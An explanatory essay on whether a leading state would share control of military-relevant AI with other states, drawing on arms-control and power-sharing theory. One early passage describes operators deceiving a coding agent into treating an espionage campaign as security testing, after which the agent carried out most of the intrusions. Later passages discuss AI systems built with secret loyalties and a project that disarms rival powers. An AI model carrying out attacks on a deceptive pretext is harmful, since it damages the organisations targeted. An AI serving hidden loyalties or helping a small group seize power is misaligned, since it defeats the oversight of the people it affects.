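# Would governments share control of military-relevant AI with other states?

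## What would it mean for a state to share control of AI?

Military-relevant AI is AI whose possession changes what a state can do by force or threat. It includes software that steers drones or picks out targets. It also includes general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, when they help with cyber operations, weapons research or military planning. A government with power over such AI shares control when it gives other states a real say in how companies build the AI and what anyone may do with it.

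Whether a government would share control of military-relevant AI is partly a question about power in general, and political scientists have theories about when rulers give some of theirs up. Nuclear weapons and satellites offer historical comparisons, and since 2025 governments have also had to make decisions about AI itself. But people use "sharing control" loosely, both for an exchange of test results between two agencies and for a world body that would own every advanced model. A government might gladly agree to the exchange but never consider the world body.

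### Why a general-purpose model counts

Companies train general-purpose models mostly to write software, answer questions and do office work, but the same skills are useful to armed forces. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that an algorithm that optimises supply chains can also coordinate a swarm of drones on a battlefield. They contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and its own visible facilities. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's other forces.

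Cyber operations provide the clearest evidence so far that a state can use a commercial AI product for espionage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators deceived a commercial coding agent (a model that carries out long programming tasks by itself) into treating the job as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's output by hand because it sometimes invented results.

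Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, models attacked a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the figures measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

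A government therefore cannot share only a model's civilian capabilities, but it can give others a version with safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Mythos has some safeguards lifted, and far fewer customers could use it. How well this approach works depends on the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects no developer can currently build safeguards that withstand every attempt to bypass them.

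### Who holds the strongest AI

American companies make the most capable AI models in late 2026, with Chinese developers some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Those data run to about the start of 2026, but later estimates are similar. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a gap of six to seven months, which it says would be thirteen or fourteen if Chinese companies could not closely follow American ones. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese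 models may fall behind by up to nine months as their developers face pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a quite different result from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analysis found that the gap in benchmark scores fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in the autumn. On a test called LiveBench, a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. This need not contradict the other measures, because a two-point difference can take months to close, and a test on which the leaders have similar scores may separate them poorly. They were far apart on the simulated network attack. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China how large would be enough, and getting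 no clear answer.

The leading state is the one whose government can direct or restrict the most capable AI at a given time, currently the United States. An outside state is any state, ally or rival, that lacks such control and might want a share of it. With respect to the best American models, China is an outside state, as France and Japan are, although it makes strong models of its own. Together, China and the United States have about 90% of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

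None of these models belongs to a government. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes states as regulating markets and controlling inputs such as advanced chips, while private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. But a government has legal power over firms on its territory. In the United States, regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let the Commerce Department send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular export now needs a licence. The department needs no new statute or published criteria to do this. It sent such a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ten days earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls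 AI models over US security concerns*, President Trump had signed an order for voluntary government vetting of advanced models, but the power to compel Anthropic came from ordinary export law.

Export law mainly lets Washington stop companies from doing things. Washington could cut off a French bank's access to an AI system in an afternoon, but the law gives it no obvious way to make Anthropic build a system the company does not want to build, or let French officials take part in decisions about training. A leading state that promised another government a vote over an AI system would also have to bind the company that builds it.

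Whoever controls the AI also gets the income, security and influence that come with holding power, which political scientists call the spoils. The income comes from selling access to the AI. A state gains security if its own engineers find and repair weaknesses before an enemy finds them, and it gains influence because other governments must ask it for the technology.

### Degrees of sharing

The least a leading state can share is information about risks. For example, the British and American governments both worked on tests of Kimi K3 and published the results. But governments have reasons to withhold even some of this information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts what the two institutes might share with their counterparts in other countries into three tiers. "No brainers" are in both institutes' interest to share, a grey area needs more thought, and the two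 would probably not gain by sharing "high trust" information. The worry is that the material could leak or be misused by whoever obtains it.

Access for testing goes further, because another state's experts handle the model themselves. Anthropic credits several bodies, including UK AISI and the US government, with spending thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Testers can report weaknesses, but the right to test does not include a right to forbid the release.

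Under licensed use, the supplier sets the terms on which foreign customers can use the model for their own purposes. A ministry in an allied country might pay to have a model search its networks for flaws. The model normally stays on the supplier's computers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the supplier can cut off access.

Benefit-sharing means giving others money, goods or restricted use of AI, but no say over it. It is a deliberate effort to spread the gains further than ordinary trade, such as selling licences at the market price, would. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three forms. A leading state or its companies can share resources, for instance through a common pool of computing power modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They can share access, by charging less in poorer countries.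 Or they can share profits, perhaps through a global fund that buys stakes in AI companies and pays dividends abroad. Sharing resources is most likely to worry a leading state, because it can help recipients build capable AI of their own.

A state could share control by giving other states a veto over some uses of its AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hypothetical AI chips with attached devices that enforce agreed rules, which would let other states block a leading state from using its own computing power. According to the paper, they would probably not do so often. The veto's purpose would be to let states that had fallen behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

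Several governments could jointly own an AI project and vote on its decisions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies, together with companies, carry out the largest training runs as a single project. If the United States kept a majority of the votes, its partners could give their views but could not block a decision. They would share control only over questions on which the United States could lose a vote.

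The fullest form of shared control is an international body with a monopoly, which the paper on hardware guarantees also describes. All frontier development would move into one shared international project, and the members would verify that nobody was building advanced AI elsewhere. This goes well beyond an inspectorate such as the International AI Agency that Belfield also proposes, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency would set safeguards and monitor compliance while countries and companies kept building their own models.

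### Where shared control begins

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the receiver enough to shift that balance. The boundary is fuzzy, as the paper says, because a very large payment that the giver can never take back starts to look like power-sharing, even though it is only money.

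A test based on decisions draws a sharper line. Control is shared when another state can block or decide some uses of the AI, not just use it or profit from it. A veto is the minimum that passes this test. Information, testing, licences and benefits do not pass, however valuable they are to the recipient, because the leading state still makes the decisions about the AI. A seat on an advisory commission also fails unless the commission can bind the government that set it up. The two tests usually agree, but a veto over something the leading state never meant to do would pass the decision test without shifting any power.

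An ally that relies on a model the supplier can switch off is a hard case. Suppose the ally's banks and electricity companies use an American model to find holes in their networks. The ally becomes safer, and part of the gain lasts after the service ends, since repaired holes stay repaired. If the gain is large enough, michel's definition might count it as power-sharing. But the ally does not share control, because it decides nothing about the model. It cannot stop the United States from using the same system against a third country, and it cannot keep its own service running. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the events of June 2026 that a producing state can withdraw access in days, without notice and without regard to alliances. Clare and colleagues point out that some forms of benefit-sharing create a dependence which leading states may use to influence the recipient. Licensed use can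 therefore make an ally safer while giving the leading state more influence over it.

It would not take much to give the ally some control. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. If a guarantee required the ally's consent before its access was cut off, and the ally could somehow enforce it, the ally would have a say over that one decision. A copy of the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, would give it more control, because it could run the model privately on its own computers and nobody else could switch it off. The ally would control its own copy but have no veto over what the Americans did with theirs.

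Some outside states already have something like shared control without any agreement. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, and anyone with enough computing power can run it. But publishing them was a company's decision about one model, which is some way behind the best, and Beijing could restrict the release of the next one.

### The question

Governments already practise the lower degrees of sharing. Researchers have designed schemes for a veto, joint ownership or an international monopoly over AI, but there is no working example of any of them. Would the leading state ever move from the lower degrees of sharing to one of these?

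States may be much more willing to share control of AI before they know who will win the race to develop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a moment when neither the United States nor China knows which of them will be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A state with a 20% chance of ending up with everything might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of everything. The expected share is the same either way, so the state prefers the guarantee if it values getting the first 20% at more than a fifth of the value of getting everything. That is a natural assumption about a government that cares above all about not losing everything. Once one state has won, it is choosing between 100% and 20%, so it no longer has this reason to share.

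In late 2026, the United States is somewhere between those two moments. It leads by months but has not won a permanent advantage. The higher degrees of sharing would require it to give up things it now has.

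## What would a leading government lose by sharing?

The main benefits a leading state gets from controlling the most capable AI are a military advantage, income, bargaining power over its allies and some protection from its rivals. Sharing control with another state reduces some of these benefits, but others stay the same or even grow.

### What sharing does to each part of the spoils

A state's military advantage shrinks as other states catch up. Even a temporary advantage can be valuable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian forces. Giving partners a veto over the use of a model would reduce the advantage even if nobody caught up, because the United States could not be sure that its partners would let it use its better model in a war.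 It would lose less by sharing with an ally, because a stronger ally adds to their joint strength against a third country.

Of the things a leading government might lose by sharing control, income is the most likely to grow instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that frontier AI costs a great deal to develop but little to supply to one more customer, so new foreign buyers add mostly profit. A leading state can sell access without sharing control, but given what happened in June 2026, a foreign bank might pay more for a service that Washington could not switch off alone. Handing over model weights is riskier, since the buyers could become competitors.

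A leading government has bargaining power over its allies when it can refuse them something they need. An ally with an enforceable guarantee of access, or its own copy of the weights, has less reason to give anything in return. But allies have bargaining power too. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) list the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as critical to the supply chain for advanced chips, and suggest that other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking components until the leading state gave them its model weights. If such threats are credible, the United States has less bargaining power to lose than one would expect from its technical lead.

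A state can share some knowledge about safety without becoming less protected. Suppose American researchers find a way to stop a model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen. The method would work just as well in America after Chinese companies adopted it, and Americans would be safer because the terrorist couldn't turn to a Chinese model. Fearon thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in limiting such dangers, although he expects the technology's civilian uses to make this extremely difficult. Other defensive knowledge loses value when it is shared. If Washington tells foreign governments about a flaw in widely used software, they will repair it, and American spies can no longer use it.

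Refusing to share can also make a leading state less safe. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries left out of a dominant AI project might steal its weights, attack its facilities or take shortcuts on safety in their own projects. They recommend giving these countries major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but are reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. A leading state might therefore gain some protection without giving up any votes.

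### When another state's gain is a loss

An agreement can make two states better off but benefit one more than the other. A state that cares about absolute gains considers only its own improvement, while one that cares about relative gains also considers its partner's, since the partner might later use its new strength against it.

In 1988 Joseph Grieco defended the second view, which he attributed to realism, the school that stresses the lack of any authority above states. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that liberal scholars had misunderstood how much this lack of authority discourages states from cooperating. He wrote a state's utility as

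U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much it minds a gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tries the formula on a state that expects to gain 25 units while its partner gains 60. If k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it just about agrees. If k were 0.8, the result would be −3 and the state would refuse.

Lieshout objects that Grieco left out what happens if there is no agreement. A state that faces destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. But taking this into account makes sharing less attractive to a state that is already ahead. The United States would have to compare any agreement with keeping its lead, and it might refuse an agreement even if it would gain more than its partner.

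*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more states. For example, two states can each gain 10 units from a deal. If they are the only states, the deal leaves the gap between them unchanged, and a state that cares only about the gap has no reason to sign. If there are eight others, both signatories gain 10 units relative to each of the eight.

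Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why states care about relative gains by the constraints they face, without assuming that some states have different preferences from others. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this to the economics of firms. A firm wants profit whether it has a hundred competitors or none, but it behaves differently in the two cases. Similarly, a state worries about its partner's gains when the partner could use them to threaten it. The worry is greatest when one side could eliminate the other, because the victim may never get a chance to retaliate.

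Two years later, Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), disagreeing mostly about assumptions. Grieco thought Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows.

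Powell's explanation seems the most useful for AI because it allows k to differ from one partner to another. The United States has much more reason to fear a stronger China than a stronger France. The United States and China also dominate computing power for frontier AI, so their situation is close to Snidal's case of two states. Concern about relative gains can therefore explain why the United States would refuse China a share of control. It explains a refusal to France less well, since the main loss there would be bargaining power.

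### Could a lead become decisive?

A lead of a few months would be worth far more if the leading government could use it to end the competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage." Such a lead would bring what Powell later called "contingent spoils," gains that begin only once one side has a monopoly of force.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for expecting such an advantage in order to criticise it, and MacAskill and Hadshar give a more sympathetic version. Together they suggest an argument with five premises:

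1. Developers will soon be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.
2. The people in charge of the first such project will be able to make the AI obey them.
3. The AI will speed up AI research itself, so a small lead will quickly become a huge one.
4. The leader will turn its better AI into far greater economic and military strength.
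5. That strength will be enough to overcome every other state before any of them can stop it.

MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project that automates more than 99% of the economy, rapidly builds its own army and disarms other powers without bloodshed. They call this speculative, and say it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how much one project can do without outside help. The scenario could also fail because the developers might lose control of the AI.

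One objection to the third premise is that rivals might catch up quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI at level 30 might easily dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the leader may need a very wide gap. Rivals can narrow the gap by training on the outputs of the leader's models, and ChinaTalk estimates that China already halves its lag by following American companies closely. Rivals can also steal the weights. Most observers in 2025 put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. If these methods fail, a rival could sabotage or bomb a data centre.

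These obstacles might not be enough if AI began to improve its own algorithms very quickly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes gradual from abrupt improvement. A state that is behind can wait if improvement is gradual, but if capabilities jump, it has more reason to attack before the leader becomes too strong. The paper does not settle which case will occur. It also notes that models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and other tasks together, so the first developer to pass one important threshold may well be the first to pass many.

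Armed forces may also be slow to use what AI invents, which casts doubt on the fourth premise. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but somebody would still have to build factories and train units to use it. Fearon argues that the state that gains most militarily may be the one that best reorganises its defence industry. The former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Believers in a decisive advantage can answer that AI will do much of this work as well. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with larger production. But robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks, so for now slow adoption makes a sudden victory less likely.

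Nuclear deterrence is the main objection to the fifth premise. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent. To disarm one, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, in an operation it could never test. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, since the opponent could smuggle in small nuclear devices.

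Pruet and colleagues give a reason to be less confident. They imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, researchers would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, which might make missile submarines much easier to find. Fearon answers that a threatened state would adapt, for example by using decoys or moving submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal. This is persuasive for a nuclear power that has time to react, but it doesn't apply to the many countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

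If these objections are right, the leading state has less to lose by sharing, because its lead would be temporary or would not let it dominate its main rivals. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that beliefs about AI's power can affect stability whether or not they are accurate. A president who expects AI to provide a decisive advantage will see sharing control as giving that advantage away.

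Doubts about a decisive advantage also do not make it safe to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their view with two states that each decide whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. With these payoffs, a state never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the paper's further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

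### A secure share or a chance of everything

Uncertainty about who will win can make sharing attractive even to the leading state. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units. If the leading state keeps control, it has a 60% chance of getting all of it and a 40% chance of getting nothing. If it shares control, it gets 50 units for certain.

If the state values each extra unit equally, it compares an average of 60 with 50 and keeps control. Now suppose it has diminishing returns, so the first units matter most because survival and basic security depend on them. One simple way to represent this is to take the square root of the number of units, which makes the whole prize worth 10 and half of it about 7.1.

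| How the state values units | Keep control | Share control | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit equally | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 50 | Keep |
| With diminishing returns | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 7.1 | Share |

The second state would accept any secure share above 36 units, because the square root of 36 is 6. The minimum share it would accept rises as its lead grows. Once its chance of winning passes about 71%, it too prefers the gamble to a secure half.

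Suppose nuclear deterrence prevents the winner in this example from conquering its rivals, so it gets only 75 units and the loser keeps 25. With diminishing returns, the gamble is now worth about 7.2, slightly more than the secure half. The winner gets less than before, but losing is much less harmful, so a cautious state has less need of the insurance that sharing provides.

Lieshout notes that states generally avoid risks when pursuing gains but accept them to avoid losses. A government that thinks of its present lead as its own may therefore see a guaranteed half share as a loss, and gamble to avoid it.

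### Who inside the leading state would lose?

A state's choice also depends on whose gains and losses count. The companies and their investors receive most of the income from AI, and the government gets some of it in tax. The armed forces get better weapons and more freedom to act. The public may gain from cheaper services and greater security, though how much it gains depends on politics. The president and a few officials hold much of the bargaining power over allies, and can cut off foreign access under existing export law.

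A foreign veto would therefore hurt the executive and the armed forces most. Companies might dislike a veto that delayed a product, but they could welcome an agreement that protected sales to allies. Half of the benefits might give many citizens nearly all the security and prosperity they want, while a president with larger ambitions might value the other half much more than they do.

A president might also want sole control of AI for use at home. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Forethought describes how AI far more capable than today's could remove this check. A head of government could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and civil service later use. A small group could also keep the best tools for hacking, weapons design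 and political strategy to itself. Tax revenue from AI companies might add to the danger because, as in many resource-rich countries, a government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens has less reason to care whether they prosper.

For this reason Forethought recommends spreading decisions about AI across several institutions and, where possible, several countries. It suggests international agreements like the wartime Quebec Agreement between the United States and Britain on the atomic bomb, and says that allied nations would ideally help oversee any centralised AI project. A president can dismiss an official or pressure a company that depends on government contracts, but a foreign government is harder to control. The president's opponents could therefore find a foreign government's veto useful, even though its independence makes the veto unwelcome to the president.

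MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate the benefit with a deliberately simple calculation. If each leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' intentions are unrelated. Political movements cross borders and leaders can make deals, so the risk would probably be higher. An allied government might also tolerate abuses in the United States in return for better access to AI.

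Domestic opponents also have reasons to hesitate about sharing control. A party that expects to win the next election would be bound by the foreign veto once in office, and voters may dislike foreign control more than they fear their own government. Forethought hopes that politicians will accept limits now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. It concedes that a powerful leader could later remove many of these safeguards, but expects this to be harder if other powerful actors would lose out and could resist.

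## When do rulers concede power at home instead of repressing?

No state has yet shared control of its best AI, but rulers have often had to decide whether to share power with people in their own countries. A ruler who faces a revolt can repress the opponents, which means using force to defeat or deter them, or make a concession, which means giving them something to prevent a fight. The ruler can end a temporary concession, such as a subsidy, the next year, but an institutional concession, such as the right to vote, is much harder to take back.

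### Why a wealthy elite would give others the vote

During the nineteenth century, most Western societies let many more people vote, and governments then taxed the rich more heavily. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich elite extended the vote because it feared a revolution and because the poor would not have trusted a smaller concession.

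In their theory, the poor are a majority but can threaten a revolution only occasionally, for example after a lost war or during a slump. When they can, the elite would like to buy them off. But the poor know that once the danger has passed, the elite will have no reason to keep paying, and nothing will make them honor a promise to do so. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. If threats are rare, the poor can expect only a few payments, so a revolution is worth more to them than the payments are.

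The vote solves this problem because the poor keep it after the unrest ends. They are the majority, so they can set taxes every year, whether or not they could still mount a revolution. In the model, the elite would lose everything they own in a revolution, so they prefer to give the poor the vote.

The theory implies that the poor are less likely to get the vote if they are well organised. When they can threaten a revolution often, the elite must keep paying them, so the poor can trust the payments to continue even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, introduced a basic welfare state in the 1880s without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. The contrast is weaker than this suggests because German men over 25 could already vote by then, although landlords controlled much of the rural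 vote and the parliament could not appoint ministers.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) reviewed this work when it gave Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the Nobel prize in economics. In its simplified version of the theory, the elite extend the vote only because of the commitment problem. If both sides could make binding promises, the elite would keep power, stop seizing other people's income and accept an agreed payment instead, and both sides would be richer.

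In the original model, every revolution succeeds and the elite cannot resist. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book adds repression as a third option besides granting payments or votes. The elite repress if they expect to keep more that way, after the costs of repression, than by giving up power without a fight. The Academy mentions the responses to the attempted revolutions in France in 1830 and Britain in 1848 as examples of repression.

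Even the vote can be reversed. In another of their models, the elite can retake power in a coup, and here the poor have the commitment problem. They would like to promise low taxes in return for peace, but would have reason to raise them once the danger of a coup had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind Latin American countries that alternated between democracy and dictatorship. The Academy is more optimistic that democracies last, and notes that all 27 countries in one dataset that were democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. But comparing two dates misses any collapse in between, such as Germany's in 1933.

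An elite can also leave voting rights in place but weaken their effect. After the American Civil War, formerly enslaved people in the South gained the right to vote, but landowners kept the plantation system going through intimidation, violence and later disenfranchisement.

### What counts as sharing power

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023) defines power-sharing in a way that accounts for this gap. An arrangement must divide the spoils between the ruler and a challenger, and it must shift enough power to the challenger that the ruler would lose something by breaking the deal.

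A deal that does not shift power is a "pure spoils transfer." Saudi citizens, for instance, get well-paid public jobs and in return stay out of organised politics. They are richer, but they cannot make the king keep paying. The difference between transferring wealth and transferring power is close to the one between sharing the benefits of AI and sharing control of it.

Institutions can provide the shift in power. After 1688, the English Parliament approved the Crown's budget for only one year at a time, so the king had to ask it for money every year. Courts can also penalize a ruler for breaking a deal. But a ruler can close a weak parliament or ignore a weak court. In 2019 Sudan's military promised elections within 39 months, but few had reason to trust the promise because no institution could force the military to keep it. Rulers with weak institutions therefore have the most trouble making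 a believable promise, even though they have the greatest need to make one.

Empirical support is also limited for the conventional view that legislatures stabilise autocracies by helping leaders make credible promises to other members of the regime, according to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (*Comparative Political Studies*, 2025). One reason the paper gives is that nobody can measure such promises directly.

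Acemoglu and Robinson explain why a frightened ruler would hand power to an institution. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, makes the more basic objection that they assume the institution will be strong enough to stop the ruler from taking that power back. In a dictatorship, no independent authority can enforce agreements and violence is the last resort, so the institution's strength must come from somebody's ability to fight.

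Rulers sometimes directly give their opponents the ability to punish broken promises. They let rebels keep their weapons after a civil war, or put a rival in charge of the defence ministry. In Iraq, the Kurdish region had its own militia, the Peshmerga, which could fight back if the government in Baghdad broke its promises of autonomy. But when wars with the United States weakened Baghdad, the Kurds also used this militia and their existing government to become independent in practice.

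An agreement in Chad turned out worse for the government. In 1979, the three main warring parties divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among themselves. The defence minister then attacked the government with his own troops, and had won by 1982. Sharing power strengthens whoever receives it, which Paine (2024) calls the "threat-enhancing effect" in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*.

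### When both sides accept a deal

According to Paine, a peaceful deal to share power needs three conditions:

1. The opposition would revolt if the ruler never shared power.
2. The opposition prefers the best deal the ruler can offer to a revolt.
3. The ruler prefers sharing power to facing a revolt.

Meng and colleagues illustrate the need for a credible threat with two African presidents. Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, took office without broad support, and his rivals could have removed him, so he had to share power. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire was a national hero of the independence movement and could govern without sharing power. A threat to leave can work as well as a threat to revolt. Medieval merchants could hide their wealth from the tax collector, and many monarchs gave towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade.

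The opposition may reject a deal if it doubts that the ruler will honour it, or accept one and then use its new position to seize everything. Scholars disagree about whether sharing power has more typically led to coups or peace in Africa since independence. Philip Roessler argues that rulers who bring rival ethnic groups into government make coups easier, and that their promises are too weak to remove the temptation to stage one. Anne Meng thinks that a place in government can give rivals a reason to keep the peace by securing their future income. The outcome in a given country may depend on whether the parties trust each other. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, propose that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because their leaders and commanders learned to rely on each other during the fighting.

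Many theories assume that rulers care most about staying in office, and so take their willingness to concede for granted. Paine assumes instead that a ruler wants the most income over time and values office as a way to get it. Such a ruler might risk a revolt, and perhaps lose everything, rather than accept a safe future with much less. People around the ruler can also block a deal. After a civil war, for example, generals may refuse to serve beside former rebels who killed their comrades.

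### A worked example

A simplified version of Paine's model shows how strongly the threat-enhancing effect can change a ruler's choice. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Each year a country produces a prize worth 1, which the ruler controls. Both sides value next year's prize at d = 0.9 times this year's. In any year, the opposition is able to revolt with probability r = 0.2. If it revolts, it wins the whole prize forever with probability p = 0.5, and otherwise gets nothing from then on. The values below are yearly averages that give less weight to later years.

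Suppose the opposition can revolt this year. If the ruler relies on temporary concessions, the most generous policy is to hand over the entire prize in every year of threat and nothing in quiet years. This year has a weight of 1 − d in the average, and all later years together have a weight of d. Since a fraction r of the later years will also be years of threat, the policy is worth

1 − d + dr = 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28

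to the opposition. Temporary concessions are enough only if this is at least p. A revolt is worth 0.5, so they fail. If the opposition could revolt in 45% of years instead of 20%, the same policy would be worth just over 0.5 and would succeed, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany.

Now suppose the ruler can give the opposition a permanent share s of the prize. The opposition receives s every year, and the ruler can add the remaining 1 − s in years of threat. To prevent a revolt, the ruler needs

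s + 0.28(1 − s) ≥ 0.5,

which requires a share of about 0.31. The ruler then keeps an average of 0.5. A fight would also give the ruler 0.5 on average before counting any damage, so if fighting costs anything at all, the ruler prefers to share.

This assumes that a larger share doesn't make the opposition stronger. Suppose instead that the opposition uses its share, s, to recruit soldiers or gain influence in the army, so that its chance of winning a revolt becomes 0.5 + 0.4s. A larger share then makes both the deal and a revolt more attractive, and the ruler has to give away about 0.69 before the opposition is better off taking the deal.

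| | Sharing leaves the opposition's strength unchanged | Sharing strengthens the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent share needed | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Opposition's chance of winning a revolt after the deal | 50% | 78% |
| Ruler's average income after the deal | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Ruler's average income from fighting at once, before damage | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the ruler fights at once, the opposition still has only a 50% chance of winning. For simplicity, this example assumes that only the ruler suffers the damage from fighting, whereas in Paine's own model fighting shrinks the prize for whichever side wins. The ruler then rejects a deal that would have guaranteed peace and fights instead, unless fighting would destroy more than 55% of the half of the prize the ruler can expect to win.

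The opposition is now the side that cannot make a credible commitment. Suppose fighting would destroy 40% of what the ruler expects to win, leaving the ruler with 0.3 of the total at stake, while the opposition expects 0.5. Both would be better off if the opposition took 0.6 and the ruler kept 0.4. But after the deal the opposition would have a 78% chance of winning a revolt, so it could not credibly promise to settle for 0.6.

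A revolt is possible even if fighting is so destructive that the ruler would rather share power. If the opposition expects the ruler to do so at the next threat, it may accept the whole prize this year and wait. In the example, waiting is worth about 0.6 to the opposition, more than the 0.5 it expects from revolting now. But a ruler who knows that the opposition will always wait has no reason to share power. Neither side can then settle on a predictable policy, so in Paine's model the ruler sometimes shares power and sometimes offers only money, and the opposition sometimes accepts the money and sometimes revolts. Researchers have debated similar unpredictable outcomes in the original model by Acemoglu and Robinson, who issued a correction in 2018.

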